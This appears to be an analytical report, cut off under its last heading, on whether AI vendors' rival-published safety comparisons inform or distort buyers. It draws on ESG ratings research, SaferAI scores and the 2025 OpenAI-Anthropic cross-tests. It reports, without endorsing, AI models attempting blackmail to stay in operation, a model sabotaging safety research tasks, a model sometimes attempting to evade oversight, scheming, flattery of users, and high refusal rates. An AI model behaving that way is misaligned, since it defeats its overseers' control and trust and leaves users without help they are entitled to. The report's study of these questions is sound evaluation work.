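# Safety comparisons published by competitors: do they inform buyers or distort their choices?

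## What a rival-produced safety comparison is, and what informing a buyer means

Companies that compete for the same customers often publish comparisons of one another, and in artificial intelligence these now cover safety as well as price and performance. The safety concerns range from a product leaking a customer's address to a model helping someone build a weapon or working around the people supervising it. A rival-produced comparison is a published comparison written by one of the suppliers it covers or by a direct competitor of theirs. The author tends to come out well, which is a reason for suspicion, but people who sell against a product also tend to know its weaknesses.

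A bank choosing an AI assistant for its call centre would like to know how each supplier handles risk, including how thoroughly its staff tested the model, who can read the chat logs, and what happens when a customer reports a fault. It can't learn this from a demonstration, so it asks for documents, and it will get some. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers with an account on its trust portal read its SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the company's security and privacy controls over a stated period, most recently July 2025 to June 2026.

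The documents settle less than the bank might hope. The big suppliers now make similar promises. According to *Enterprise AI Assistant Comparison* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that is a partner of the AI developer Anthropic, the makers of Claude Enterprise, ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini Enterprise all state that they do not train on customer data by default, but the control behind that promise varies sharply with the price plan. The more technical reports are hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviewed Anthropic's system card, the long technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public.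 Cards from OpenAI and Google had similar limits.

At this point a competitor sends the bank a table.

### Tests, paperwork and bare claims

The evidence behind a comparison table matters more than how the table looks. In a behavioural comparison, the author runs the same tests on each supplier's product and reports what the product did. Anthropic published one on 9 June 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". "Aligned" here means roughly that the model acts as its makers intend and does not deceive its users or help them do harm.

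To compare its models with other developers' models, Anthropic used Petri, an open-source test kit that it released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. An AI investigator starts from a short written scenario, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model then scores the conversation. Anthropic tests its own models with a larger private version of this procedure, in which two investigators each pursue about 1,450 scenarios, or about 2,900 investigations per model. It designed that suite for Claude, so its claim about rivals rests on Petri's smaller public set of scenarios, all of them simulated. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic mostly takes rivals' figures from their own publications or public leaderboards, which is weaker evidence than one tester running the same test on every model.

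A company that runs such a comparison also decides whether to run it again. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for the successor models, list no counterpart to the Petri section. (OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* makes clear that they did not set out to produce a like-for-like ranking.)

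A posture comparison covers policies, certificates, commitments and published documents without testing any product. Omnifact (2026), which sells an AI platform with European data hosting, published one against ChatGPT Enterprise on 8 January 2026 and updated it in July. It calls ChatGPT Enterprise "a formidable product" and acknowledges that OpenAI holds SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 (for information security), ISO 42001 (for the management of AI) and FedRAMP Moderate, a US government clearance for cloud services. The table at the end has no row for any of these certificates. Its five rows cover each product's main strength, where it processes data, whether it masks personal data before a model sees it, how it organises a company's knowledge, and the choice of models. Omnifact has the better entry in the last four. In a wider table, *Evaluating Enterprise AI* (2026), Omnifact openly states which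 criteria it considers critical, and they are the ones it uses to sell its own platform.

A longer example is Singla's *10 Hardened Enterprise Support Chatbots for Security-First Buyers*, published on the site of Fini, which sells AI support agents. It ranks ten suppliers by certificates and data handling and puts Fini first. The profiles of the other nine contain a lot of useful detail, such as which ones mask personal data only if the customer turns the feature on. But the summary table also gives accuracy figures of 98% for Fini and roughly 87% to 93% for the others, and the rivals' profiles describe no test that produced their figures. A buyer could easily mistake these figures for evidence of how the products behave.

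Leading AI developers seem to publish full posture comparisons only rarely. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight of the company's own enterprise products against three audit programmes. Its sales page, *Frontier AI for the most ambitious enterprises*, names no competitor. No table has come to light in which OpenAI or Anthropic grades the other's policies. For now, these comparisons come from smaller vendors, some of which also supply the products they sell against. Omnifact, for example, competes with OpenAI even though it routes its customers' queries to OpenAI's models, among others.

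The remaining kind is the bare claim, in which a competitor asserts that a rival is unsafe or dishonest, or that its own product is safer, without offering a test or a document. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, accused the two American companies on 28 September 2026 of purposely lying about safety concerns. He argued that the technology has plateaued, that the labs train the alarming behaviour into supposedly autonomous agents, and that talk of doom props up valuations before the companies sell shares to the public. He based this on his years of building such systems. VandeHei pointed out that Sharka is pitching a competing product, and that the two labs attribute their fears to private tests and models he has never seen.

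A day later Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told CNBC that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The two accusations have the same targets but are hard to reconcile. Sharka thinks the labs have invented the danger, while Mensch wants companies to build systems that can contain and monitor increasingly autonomous agents, which assumes that uncontained agents are a problem. Mensch's accusation is easier to check, because models had recently got into systems outside their intended environments. However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Mistral itself among three companies with an F.

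Some people who aren't selling a model share part of the suspicion. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two labs appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. This is an accusation of self-interest, not of lying.

Boasts about capability can be mistaken for safety claims. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it called the model state-of-the-art in several fields, including "cyber security", by which it meant skill at security tasks. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* that OpenAI conceded in the same launch that the model still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight.

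### Risk management, disclosure, score and belief

Arguments about safety scores go wrong when people slide between four different things:

- Risk management is what a company actually does to find and reduce the harm its products can cause, published or not.
- Disclosure is what the company publishes about its risk management.
- The score is the mark that the author of a comparison gives, on the strength of disclosure or of test results.
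- The buyer's belief is how risky the customer thinks the supplier is after seeing the score.

Any of these can change without the others changing. If a chatbot vendor strips personal data out of every message but never mentions it, a competitor working from public documents will leave that cell of the comparison table blank. Singla lists the lack of a public trust portal, as of early 2026, as a drawback of Decagon, one of Fini's rivals. That describes what Decagon discloses, and its actual controls could be excellent or dreadful. Disclosure also comes in degrees. Customers with an account can read OpenAI's SOC 2 report, but someone filling in a comparison table without an account cannot.

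The opposite failure is disclosure theatre, which in this report means publishing that raises a company's score without any change in its risk management. For example, a company might add a policy page or a trust portal but manage risk exactly as before. Strictly, the term also covers a harmless case, where a company finally documents a sound practice it has followed for years. Its higher score is then more accurate. The harm comes when a buyer reads a higher score as proof that the supplier has become safer.

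Behavioural comparisons score what the product did, so they don't depend on what the company discloses. But a test result describes a product in one configuration at one time, and it leaves out how the company responds when something breaks.

Buyers can also form beliefs that the scores don't support, and Anthropic's June card is a fair example. According to Simula, the card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test it. The Simula researchers complain that Anthropic reports this and other regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The complaint is partly fair. The executive summary does mention that the model handles conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than before, but it omits the Institute's finding, and a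 busy buyer reads only the summary. The comparison with rivals wouldn't reveal the regression either, because a model can behave better than its competitors while behaving worse than its predecessor.

### Informing and distorting

A comparison informs buyers when it moves purchases towards the supplier with the lower real risk. It distorts their choices when it moves purchases away from that supplier, or towards it more than is warranted.

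To illustrate the clause about amounts, suppose supplier A has a 2% chance each year of leaking the bank's customer records, supplier B has a 1% chance, and a leak would cost the bank €500,000. B's extra safety is worth 1% of €500,000, or €5,000 a year. If a comparison persuades the bank to choose B for an extra €3,000 a year, it has informed the bank. If it frightens the bank into paying an extra €60,000, it has distorted the choice, even though B is safer. The distortion is clearest if the comparison leads the bank to choose A because A has more certificates, with nothing else in A's favour.

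Under these definitions, the author's sincerity doesn't matter, and accuracy alone isn't enough to inform a buyer. Every cell in a table can be true while the table omits the row the bank most needed. A self-interested accusation can still inform customers if it points them to a real and large fault. A comparison that changes no purchases neither informs nor distorts, whatever its quality.

Real risk also depends on the use. ChatGPT Enterprise's optional European data storage may matter a great deal to a German hospital and hardly at all to a games studio in Texas, so a single ranking may inform one of them and distort the other's choice. Nobody can look up real risk, so the evidence covers separate questions, such as whether scores track conduct or how far buyers discount a seller's claims. No study measures the whole path from a rival's table to a safer purchase.

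### A rival is not an ordinary rater

Competitors build the same sort of product, know which promises are hard to keep, and often already have the test equipment. They also have a motive to look for faults, which an outsider may lack. Omnifact, for example, tells readers that ChatGPT Enterprise's European storage applies only to newly created workspaces, and that some connectors can still fall back to processing data in the United States. OpenAI has no commercial reason to feature this prominently, and a general-purpose rater probably wouldn't cover that much detail. The information is specific, the customer can check it before signing, and it could change a decision. Simula found that Anthropic gives more information on comparisons with competitors than OpenAI or Google do, and counted this in Anthropic's favour.

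But the rival gains from the result. It searches harder for faults in the other company's product than in its own, chooses what to compare, and can leave out any comparison it would lose. It may also know less than its tone suggests, because it has no more access than any other outsider to a competitor's internal tests and incident records. The law on comparative advertising limits some of this. Whether the remaining bias misleads buyers depends largely on whether they allow for the source.

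Hardly anyone has directly studied AI comparisons produced by rivals, so the closest evidence comes from raters who are not rivals. One example is ESG ratings, which are commercial scores of companies' environmental, social and governance records, sold mainly to investors. Agencies base these ratings largely on what companies publish, and researchers have had years to compare them with the companies' later conduct. This makes them good evidence on whether what a company publishes predicts its conduct, though they are much less useful for judging what happens when the rater is also a competitor.

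An independent scorecard is a table in which a body with no competing product grades several companies on a set of criteria, usually with a total. One example is the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI developers. These scorecards cover the industry this report examines and draw on many of the documents a competitor would use, so a weakness that comes from grading documents will probably also appear in a rival's posture comparison, where the rival has an interest in the result as well.

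## Choosing the criteria and their weights

The competitor chose the rows of the table it sent to the bank. Anyone who writes a comparison decides, before collecting any facts, which subjects to cover (the scope), what evidence will stand for each subject (the measurement), and how much each subject counts towards the result (the weight). These choices can put the competitor's own product ahead even if everything in the table is true.

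A company comparing its product with its competitors' might, for example, leave out personal data altogether. If it includes the subject, it could ask whether each supplier holds an ISO 27001 certificate, whether the supplier's software masks names and addresses before a model reads them, or how many customer names leaked in a thousand test conversations. These are all reasonable indicators, and a different supplier could come top on each. The company then decides whether personal data counts as much as the other criteria or twice as much.

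### Two suppliers who both come first

Suppose a bank is choosing between AI call-centre assistants from two invented suppliers, Alder and Birch. It cares about how well each product masks personal data and resists callers who try to trick it into breaking its rules, and how well each supplier deals with the faults that customers report. Somebody has marked both products out of ten, and neither supplier disputes the marks.

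| Criterion | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Masking personal data | 9 | 5 |
| Resisting trickery | 4 | 8 |
| Dealing with reported faults | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

Alder and Birch each publish a comparison table in which every mark is accurate. Alder's covers masking and faults, and Alder wins by 15 to 11. Birch's covers trickery and faults, and Birch wins by 14 to 10.

If the bank insists on seeing all three criteria, each supplier can still win by choosing the indicator for faults. Both score 6 there, but Alder answers a fault report within an hour and takes nine days to repair the fault, while Birch takes a day to answer and three days to repair. If speed of reply earns Alder 8 and Birch 4, and speed of repair earns them the reverse, Alder wins by 21 to 17 when it scores faults on reply alone, and Birch wins by the same margin when it scores them on repair alone. Either supplier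 could also keep the 6s and change the weights. Alder wins by 28 to 24 if it counts masking double, and Birch wins by 27 to 23 if it counts trickery double.

This works only because each supplier is better at something. If Alder beat Birch on all three subjects, and on every indicator a sensible person might use, no choice of rows or weights could put Birch first. So a competitor's freedom to change the ranking depends on how mixed the suppliers' actual strengths are.

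Letting both suppliers choose their own criteria also has some merit. A bank that reads both tables learns about masking from Alder and about trickery from Birch, because each has a reason to publish what the other leaves out. But it won't learn much about a subject on which both are weak, since neither gains by raising it.

### How far professional raters disagree

ESG ratings offer the best measurements of how much these choices matter. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings that six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave the 924 companies all six had rated in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement, averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, against about 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in the top tenth of Sustainalytics' ratings could be rated below average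 by another agency.

To find out why, the paper first had to make the ratings comparable. The agencies used 709 indicators between them, from 38 at Moody's ESG to 282 at Refinitiv, and organised them in incompatible ways. The paper sorted the indicators into 64 shared categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety, creating a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same thing. An indicator that only one agency used stayed on its own. Within each category, the paper averaged an agency's indicators to get that agency's score for each company.

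They then estimated how much weight each agency in effect gave to each category by finding the weighted sum of category scores that came closest to the agency's published rating. These sums accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in the original ratings, depending on the agency.

The scores and weights make it possible to split the gap between two agencies' ratings of the same company into parts. For a category that both agencies cover, let x and y be their scores, u and v their weights, and w a common weight estimated from their combined data.

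- Scope is the part of the gap that comes from categories only one of the two agencies covers.
- Measurement is (x − y) × w, added up over the shared categories. It is the gap that would remain if both agencies used the same weights.
- Weight is x × (u − w) − y × (v − w), again added up over the shared categories.

An earlier, 2020 draft of Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon's *Aggregate Confusion* applies this breakdown to the mining company Barrick Gold. On a scale where 0 is the average and each unit is one standard deviation, Refinitiv gave the company 0.52 and KLD gave it −1.10. Measurement accounted for 0.77 of the gap of about 1.6, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41. The agencies' different marks for executive pay made up about a third of the gap.

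Across all fifteen pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement on average, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. These shares varied a good deal between pairs. For KLD and MSCI, scope accounted for 81% and measurement for only 17%, probably because MSCI owns KLD and the two ratings draw on similar data. Repeating the analysis with 26 categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board raised the share of measurement to 60%. With a different statistical method, scope mattered about as much as measurement. Weight played a minor role throughout, so that result is the most robust of the three.

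The agencies disagreed even about matters of public record, not only about things that are open to different measurements, such as human rights. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a yes-or-no question, but the agencies' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.59. Product safety, the category closest to this report's subject, was among those where differences in measurement contributed most to the gaps between overall ratings.

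Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect (psychologists call it the halo effect), in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its marks in single categories. Knowing the company and the category explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Adding which agency was judging which company raised this to 62%, so about 15% of the variation came from the agency's general view of the company. One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company may mark it generously on everything. Another is that some agencies refuse a good mark to any company that leaves a question unanswered. Berg and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

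### What carries over to a competitor's table

Investors pay the ESG agencies, and the agencies don't compete with the companies they rate. They still reached very different results, mostly because they chose different subjects and indicators. A competitor makes the same choices with a financial stake in the outcome, so there's little reason to expect its choices to matter less. A buyer with ten minutes to read a comparison table should probably check what is missing and what each row actually measures before considering the weights.

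The 6% figure for weight applies less well to a vendor's table. An ESG rating combines dozens of categories, and a company's marks in them tend to move together, so changing the weights changes the rating little. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories could explain 75% of the rating. A vendor's table may have five rows whose marks point in opposite directions, as Alder's and Birch's did, and its author can set the weights after seeing the marks. The 6% describes raters with no favourite, and a motivated author could change the result more through the weights than those raters did.

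Many vendor tables, however, have no weights and no total, including Omnifact's five-row comparison with ChatGPT Enterprise. A vendor publishing such a table can influence the comparison only through scope and measurement, which mattered more than weights in the ESG data.

No study has looked for the rater effect in competitors' tables, but it is probably there, since competitors can be expected to favour their own products. It should do the most damage in rows that call for judgement, such as "strong" or "limited" governance, and the least in rows that record whether a supplier holds a given certificate. Even those rows are worth checking, given the trouble ESG agencies had with the chief executive's second job.

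Ratings can still be useful when they disagree this much. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) treats each ESG rating as a mixture of a company's true performance and noise. It estimates that noise makes up more than 60% of a score, but still finds a clear relationship between ESG performance and share returns after using several agencies' ratings to correct for the noise. That method relies on the agencies' errors being largely unrelated. Errors in competitors' tables tend to favour the companies that publish them, so collecting several tables from companies that share a strength (European hosting, for instance) would repeat the same bias. A buyer would do better with two tables from companies whose strengths differ.

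### From written policies to percentages

A detailed AI example comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that doesn't sell a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025), grades the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. This is a posture comparison. The researchers published every mark, the weights and their reasons, so readers can trace a sentence in a policy to a final score.

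The assessment has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist. A company gets 0% if its document doesn't mention the subject, and 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% depending on how fully it does. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the groups between them for the first round of marking, and two others checked the marks for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

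One criterion is whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta got 75% and Google DeepMind 10%. The criterion is a third of a subgroup, which is 80% of a larger subgroup, which is 35% of the group on analysing risks, which is a quarter of the total, so it carries about 2.3% of the final score. The 65-point difference therefore accounts for about 1.5 points overall. Meta finished with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%, so a different judgement about a few sentences would have reversed their order.

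Weights matter near the top as well. Anthropic led on treating risks and on governance, and OpenAI led on identifying and analysing them. If the first two groups on the researchers' list, identifying and analysing, counted for 30% each and the other two for 20% each, OpenAI would beat Anthropic by 32.6% to 32.1%. That weighting seems no less reasonable than equal quarters. But no weighting of the four groups could lift Cohere above Anthropic, because Cohere scored lower on all of them. Large gaps of this kind are much safer to rely on than a lead of one point. (The marks also age. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.)

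Scope made a bigger difference than either. SaferAI's 2024 ratings counted everything a company had made public. This time the researchers counted only the formal frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and would gain from a wider scope. Google DeepMind does better when research and model reports count. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard with a wider scope, gave it 20% and Meta only 5%. The narrow scope is more useful to buyers who want to know what a company has bound itself to do, and the wide one to those who want to know how much safety work it does.

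An author without a product can also include criteria that competitors would probably leave out of their own tables. For example, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%, as the researchers disclose in a footnote. Even if every mark was honest, a framework written with SaferAI's help was more likely to contain the items on SaferAI's checklist. A competitor that grades itself has a greater advantage, because it writes both the policy and the checklist.

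### Mistral's objection

In July 2026 Mistral objected to the criteria of the AI Safety Index, which had given it an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company said that the index's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral's models are open-weight, so customers can download them and run them on their own machines. The company argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models, and can build in the safety controls they need.

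Part of this argument about scope is good. Suppose a criterion covers how a developer filters harmful requests or watches for misuse. A developer that hands over its model can do little of either, however careful its customers are. If the bank runs the model on its own servers, the bank's controls matter more to its customers than anything Mistral does after release. The index's graders considered a wider set of harms, including the danger of a highly capable system escaping human control, so a failing grade there is weaker evidence about the bank's risk than it seems.

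But openness doesn't fully explain the grade. xAI also failed, although it mainly sells access to models it hosts, and Alibaba did not fail, although it has released many open-weight models. Customers who can add safeguards to a downloaded model can also remove them. Some criteria, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to open and closed developers alike. Mistral promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so. Meta published its framework in February 2025, when its best-known models were open-weight.

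Mistral also told Axios that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. Concentration of power is a fair concern, but Mistral would also expect to do well on that criterion.

### Criteria that the scorer did not write

A company that publishes a comparison can use existing requirements as criteria instead of making up its own. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. If Birch's table has a row for whether each supplier has published what the law requires, Alder can't reasonably object that Birch invented the requirement. Birch can use a company's public promise,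 like Mistral's at Seoul, in much the same way.

Another advantage of legal requirements is that they can be treated as pass or fail. In a weighted total, a good mark can make up for a bad one. Berg, Jay and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ staff, an average of 40. It could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ staff a little better and still average 40. Most people would find that trade unacceptable. If the author treats a legal minimum as pass or fail, a supplier that misses it can't make up for that with extra certificates.

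Borrowed criteria still leave the author plenty of choices. Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and note that some resemble provisions of the EU code. They did this through a framework published earlier in 2025, which three of the six researchers had helped write. An author can also leave out a standard that doesn't suit them, as Omnifact did when it omitted OpenAI's certificates from its table.

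Agreeing on subjects doesn't settle how to measure them either. In their 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues recalculated the ESG ratings using only the subjects that the agencies had in common, and gave both agencies in each pair the same weights. The average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.63, after an adjustment for the narrower spread of the new ratings, so most of the disagreement remained.

Berg, Jay and colleagues think regulators should not also fix the indicators used in ESG ratings, because that would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage anyone from finding a better one. They would prefer regulators to standardise what companies disclose, so that raters start from the same facts and argue about what those facts mean. AI suppliers, for example, might all report both how long they take to answer a fault report and how long they take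 to repair the fault. Birch could still print only the repair times, but the bank would know where to find the response times.

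## Testing a competitor's product

Suppose Birch makes a thousand tricky calls to Alder's assistant and counts how often it gives away a customer's address. Nothing Alder publishes can change the count, but Birch decides which calls to make, how to set up Alder's product and what to treat as a failure. Birch also needs Alder's permission, or at least an account.

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. This is the fullest public example in AI of companies testing a competitor's product. The conditions were unusually good, since the two companies cooperated and admitted many weaknesses in their own tests. A vendor's sales material is likely to have the same weaknesses, but the vendor is unlikely to admit them.

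### What each company tested and found

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared their results with those of four models that powered ChatGPT at the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four and left out OpenAI's o3-pro because, VentureBeat reports, it didn't work with the interface Anthropic's tools support best. Both Claude models, as well as o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly.

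Each company reached the other's models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, they gave each other special access to versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says both companies relaxed some protections outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests. If a filter blocks a harmful request, the tester can't see how the model would have responded.

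Testing without filters is a sensible way to study a model, but the bank is buying a product with the filters on. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises the same problem with Claude Fable 5, noting that a score taken without its filters applies to a version the public can't use, while a score taken with them can go out of date because Anthropic can retune the filters at any time. Two models that differ a lot in the 2025 results might behave alike, or even swap rankings, once each company's filters are back on.

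OpenAI tested whether a model keeps to its instructions when a user pushes against them, whether it resists attempts to extract forbidden content, how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes, which here means breaking a rule and perhaps lying about it afterwards. Anthropic focused on help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and sabotage. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, describes its methods. Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another agent carried out 50 longer investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand.

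| Test | Run by | Result | Weakness the tester admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 | Testers found the conversations by attacking OpenAI's models |
| StrongREJECT (attempts to obtain forbidden content) | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 well behind | Grading errors explain most of the gap between Claude and the leaders |
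| Maths tutor (keeping back the answer) | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did best | Test left out a control available to OpenAI's customers |
| Factual questions | OpenAI | Claude made fewer errors than o3 and o4-mini, but answered far less often | Models could not look anything up |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; almost no difference between the companies | Scenarios developed against OpenAI's smaller models |
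| Help with simulated misuse | Anthropic | Claude models and o3 much more resistant than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Claude models did much of the scoring |
| Alignment overall | Anthropic | o3 better than Opus 4 on most measures | Set-up may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models |

Each company published results that favoured the other. Anthropic found that its own Opus 4 was the model most likely to blow the whistle, by a small margin. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were also the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if an invented scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong enough reason. Anthropic wrote that it was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage by any of the models, but was somewhat concerned about the potential for misuse and flattery in every model except o3.

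On misuse, and on resistance to attempts to extract forbidden content, OpenAI's models differed from one another more than its best model differed from Claude. The results therefore don't show buyers which company is safer. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of supplier, and a table with one column per company would have hidden this.

### What tilted the results

OpenAI admits that a fair comparison was difficult because it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own far better.

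For the test of conflicting instructions, human testers had probed particular OpenAI models until they found conversations that made the model break its instructions. OpenAI then replayed the same user messages to the other models. This method can make equally safe models look different. If two models each fail in one conversation in a hundred, but in different ones, a test built from the first model's failures will show the first failing every time and the second almost never. The Claude models beat o3 on this test, and OpenAI noted that it expected this because the examples targeted its own models.

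Almost all of the 13 scenarios in the scheming test also came from attempts to catch out OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The test was designed with the testing organisation Apollo Research, and OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. SimpleQA, one of the factual tests, used questions that its designers chose because they were hard for ChatGPT.

A company can also gain an advantage by using its own tests. If it has run the same test for a year, it has had a year to correct the faults the test reveals. Anthropic has used the Petri test kit to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so Claude's developers have known about the kit's scenarios for longer than most of their rivals have. This history can help or hurt a company's results, depending on whether it fixed the faults it found, and readers usually can't tell whether it did.

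Unequal familiarity also affects the set-up, because a tester generally knows the best settings for its own product and has to guess at the rival's. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate channel for instructions from the business that deploys the model. In the maths tutor test, using this channel raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. The Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. That made the test more even but gave OpenAI's models lower scores than a customer who set them up properly would see. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-based set-up that departs from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Neither company seems to have meant to skew the results.

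### How a grading error changed a ranking

StrongREJECT asks a model 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. An automatic grader scores every answer, and OpenAI reports the result for the most harmful tenth of the attempts. o3 and o4-mini scored somewhat better than the Claude models. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the answers marked as failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading mistakes. The grader recognised blunt refusals well, but it often marked an answer as a failure when the model declined indirectly or steered the request towards something harmless. These mistakes affected every model, but they affected the Claude models more.

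Some metrics magnify such errors. If a model resists all 20 variations of a question but the grader wrongly marks one as a complete failure, the model scores 0.95 averaged over all 20 and 0.5 averaged over the worst two. Focusing on the worst cases makes sense for safety, since an attacker needs only one success, but it also makes the score more sensitive to grading errors.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction even though the error had made its own models look better. Readers depend heavily on a tester's willingness to check favourable results, and nobody outside OpenAI could have found this mistake from the scores alone. Anthropic's report carries a related risk because it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, and a model may well favour answers in its own style.

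### When a model declines to answer

In OpenAI's factual tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

Some invented figures with the same pattern show why this matters. Out of 100 questions, model A answers 30 and gets 15 right, while model B answers 90 and gets 45 right. A ranks first in a table of wrong answers, with 15 against B's 45, but B ranks first in a table of right answers, with 45 against 15. In a table of accuracy on answered questions, they tie at 50%.

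The right choice depends on how much a wrong answer harms the buyer. If a refusal counts as 0, a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as −c, model A scores 15 − 15c and model B scores 45 − 45c, so B is better if c is below 1 and A is better if c is above 1. For a bank whose assistant quotes mortgage terms, c is probably well above 1, because a wrong figure can lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, while a refusal only passes the caller to a member of staff. For someone brainstorming names for a café, c is close to 0.

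When OpenAI describes the two tests, it explains that a refusal is better than an inaccurate answer. But its summary, the part most people will read, stresses that the high refusal rate limits the Claude models' usefulness and recommends that Anthropic's models get specific attention on this. Both statements are fair, but someone who reads only the summary would probably mistake a cautious model for a defective one. The tests also exaggerate the problem because the models could not browse the web, and OpenAI notes that models score extremely well on these questions when they can.

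Anthropic also counted refusals, and in its tests o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate ones, about 4% in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. So each company found the other's model too quick to refuse in the situations it chose to test.

### Reading a result against the tilt

The tests can still be useful despite biases in both directions. If a buyer knows which way a test is biased, a result that goes against the bias deserves more trust than one that fits it. In Anthropic's tests, o3 came out better aligned than Opus 4, even though Claude served as an investigator and a grader and the set-up probably handicapped o3. That is strong evidence, at least about behaviour in Anthropic's scenarios. Claude's narrow win on conflicting instructions is weak evidence, because OpenAI had built that test from its own models' failures.

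A finding is also more credible when the two reports agree. Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much too willing to help with simulated misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also did poorly on OpenAI's StrongREJECT test, but o4-mini was among the strongest models on it. The tests measure different things, since Anthropic's simulated users often simply asked for help with something dangerous, while StrongREJECT disguises the request. A buyer should therefore be more confident in Anthropic's finding about GPT-4.1 than in its finding about o4-mini.

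The findings quickly became less useful to buyers, however, because OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to its tested models, before the reports came out. OpenAI's report repeatedly mentions GPT-5's improvements on faults that Anthropic had found. OpenAI may well have been right about those improvements, but the exercise did not test them.

### What sponsored drug trials show

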